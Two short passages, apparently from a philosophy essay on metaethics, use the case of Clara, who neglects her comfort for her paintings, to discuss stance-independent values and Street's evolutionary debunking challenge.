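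Someone who believes in stance-independent values can go further and say that Clara may be wrong even if she is fully informed and perfectly consistent. Or she may be right, and the people who urge her to look after herself may be overrating comfort. This view fits what many people mean when they argue about how to live. Its weakness is that Clara and her friend might both feel certain, and Street's challenge is to explain why either of them should trust that feeling.

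Clara's values haven't malfunctioned just because the machinery that produced them exists to meet her needs and is now defeating them, though the friend might also argue that they have. The taste for sweetness probably evolved because it led animals to energy-rich foods, but a person who puts saccharin in her tea isn't mistaken about what she likes. If Clara is mistaken about her paintings, the reason must lie in the paintings, her life or the people who depend on her, not in why her capacity to care evolved.
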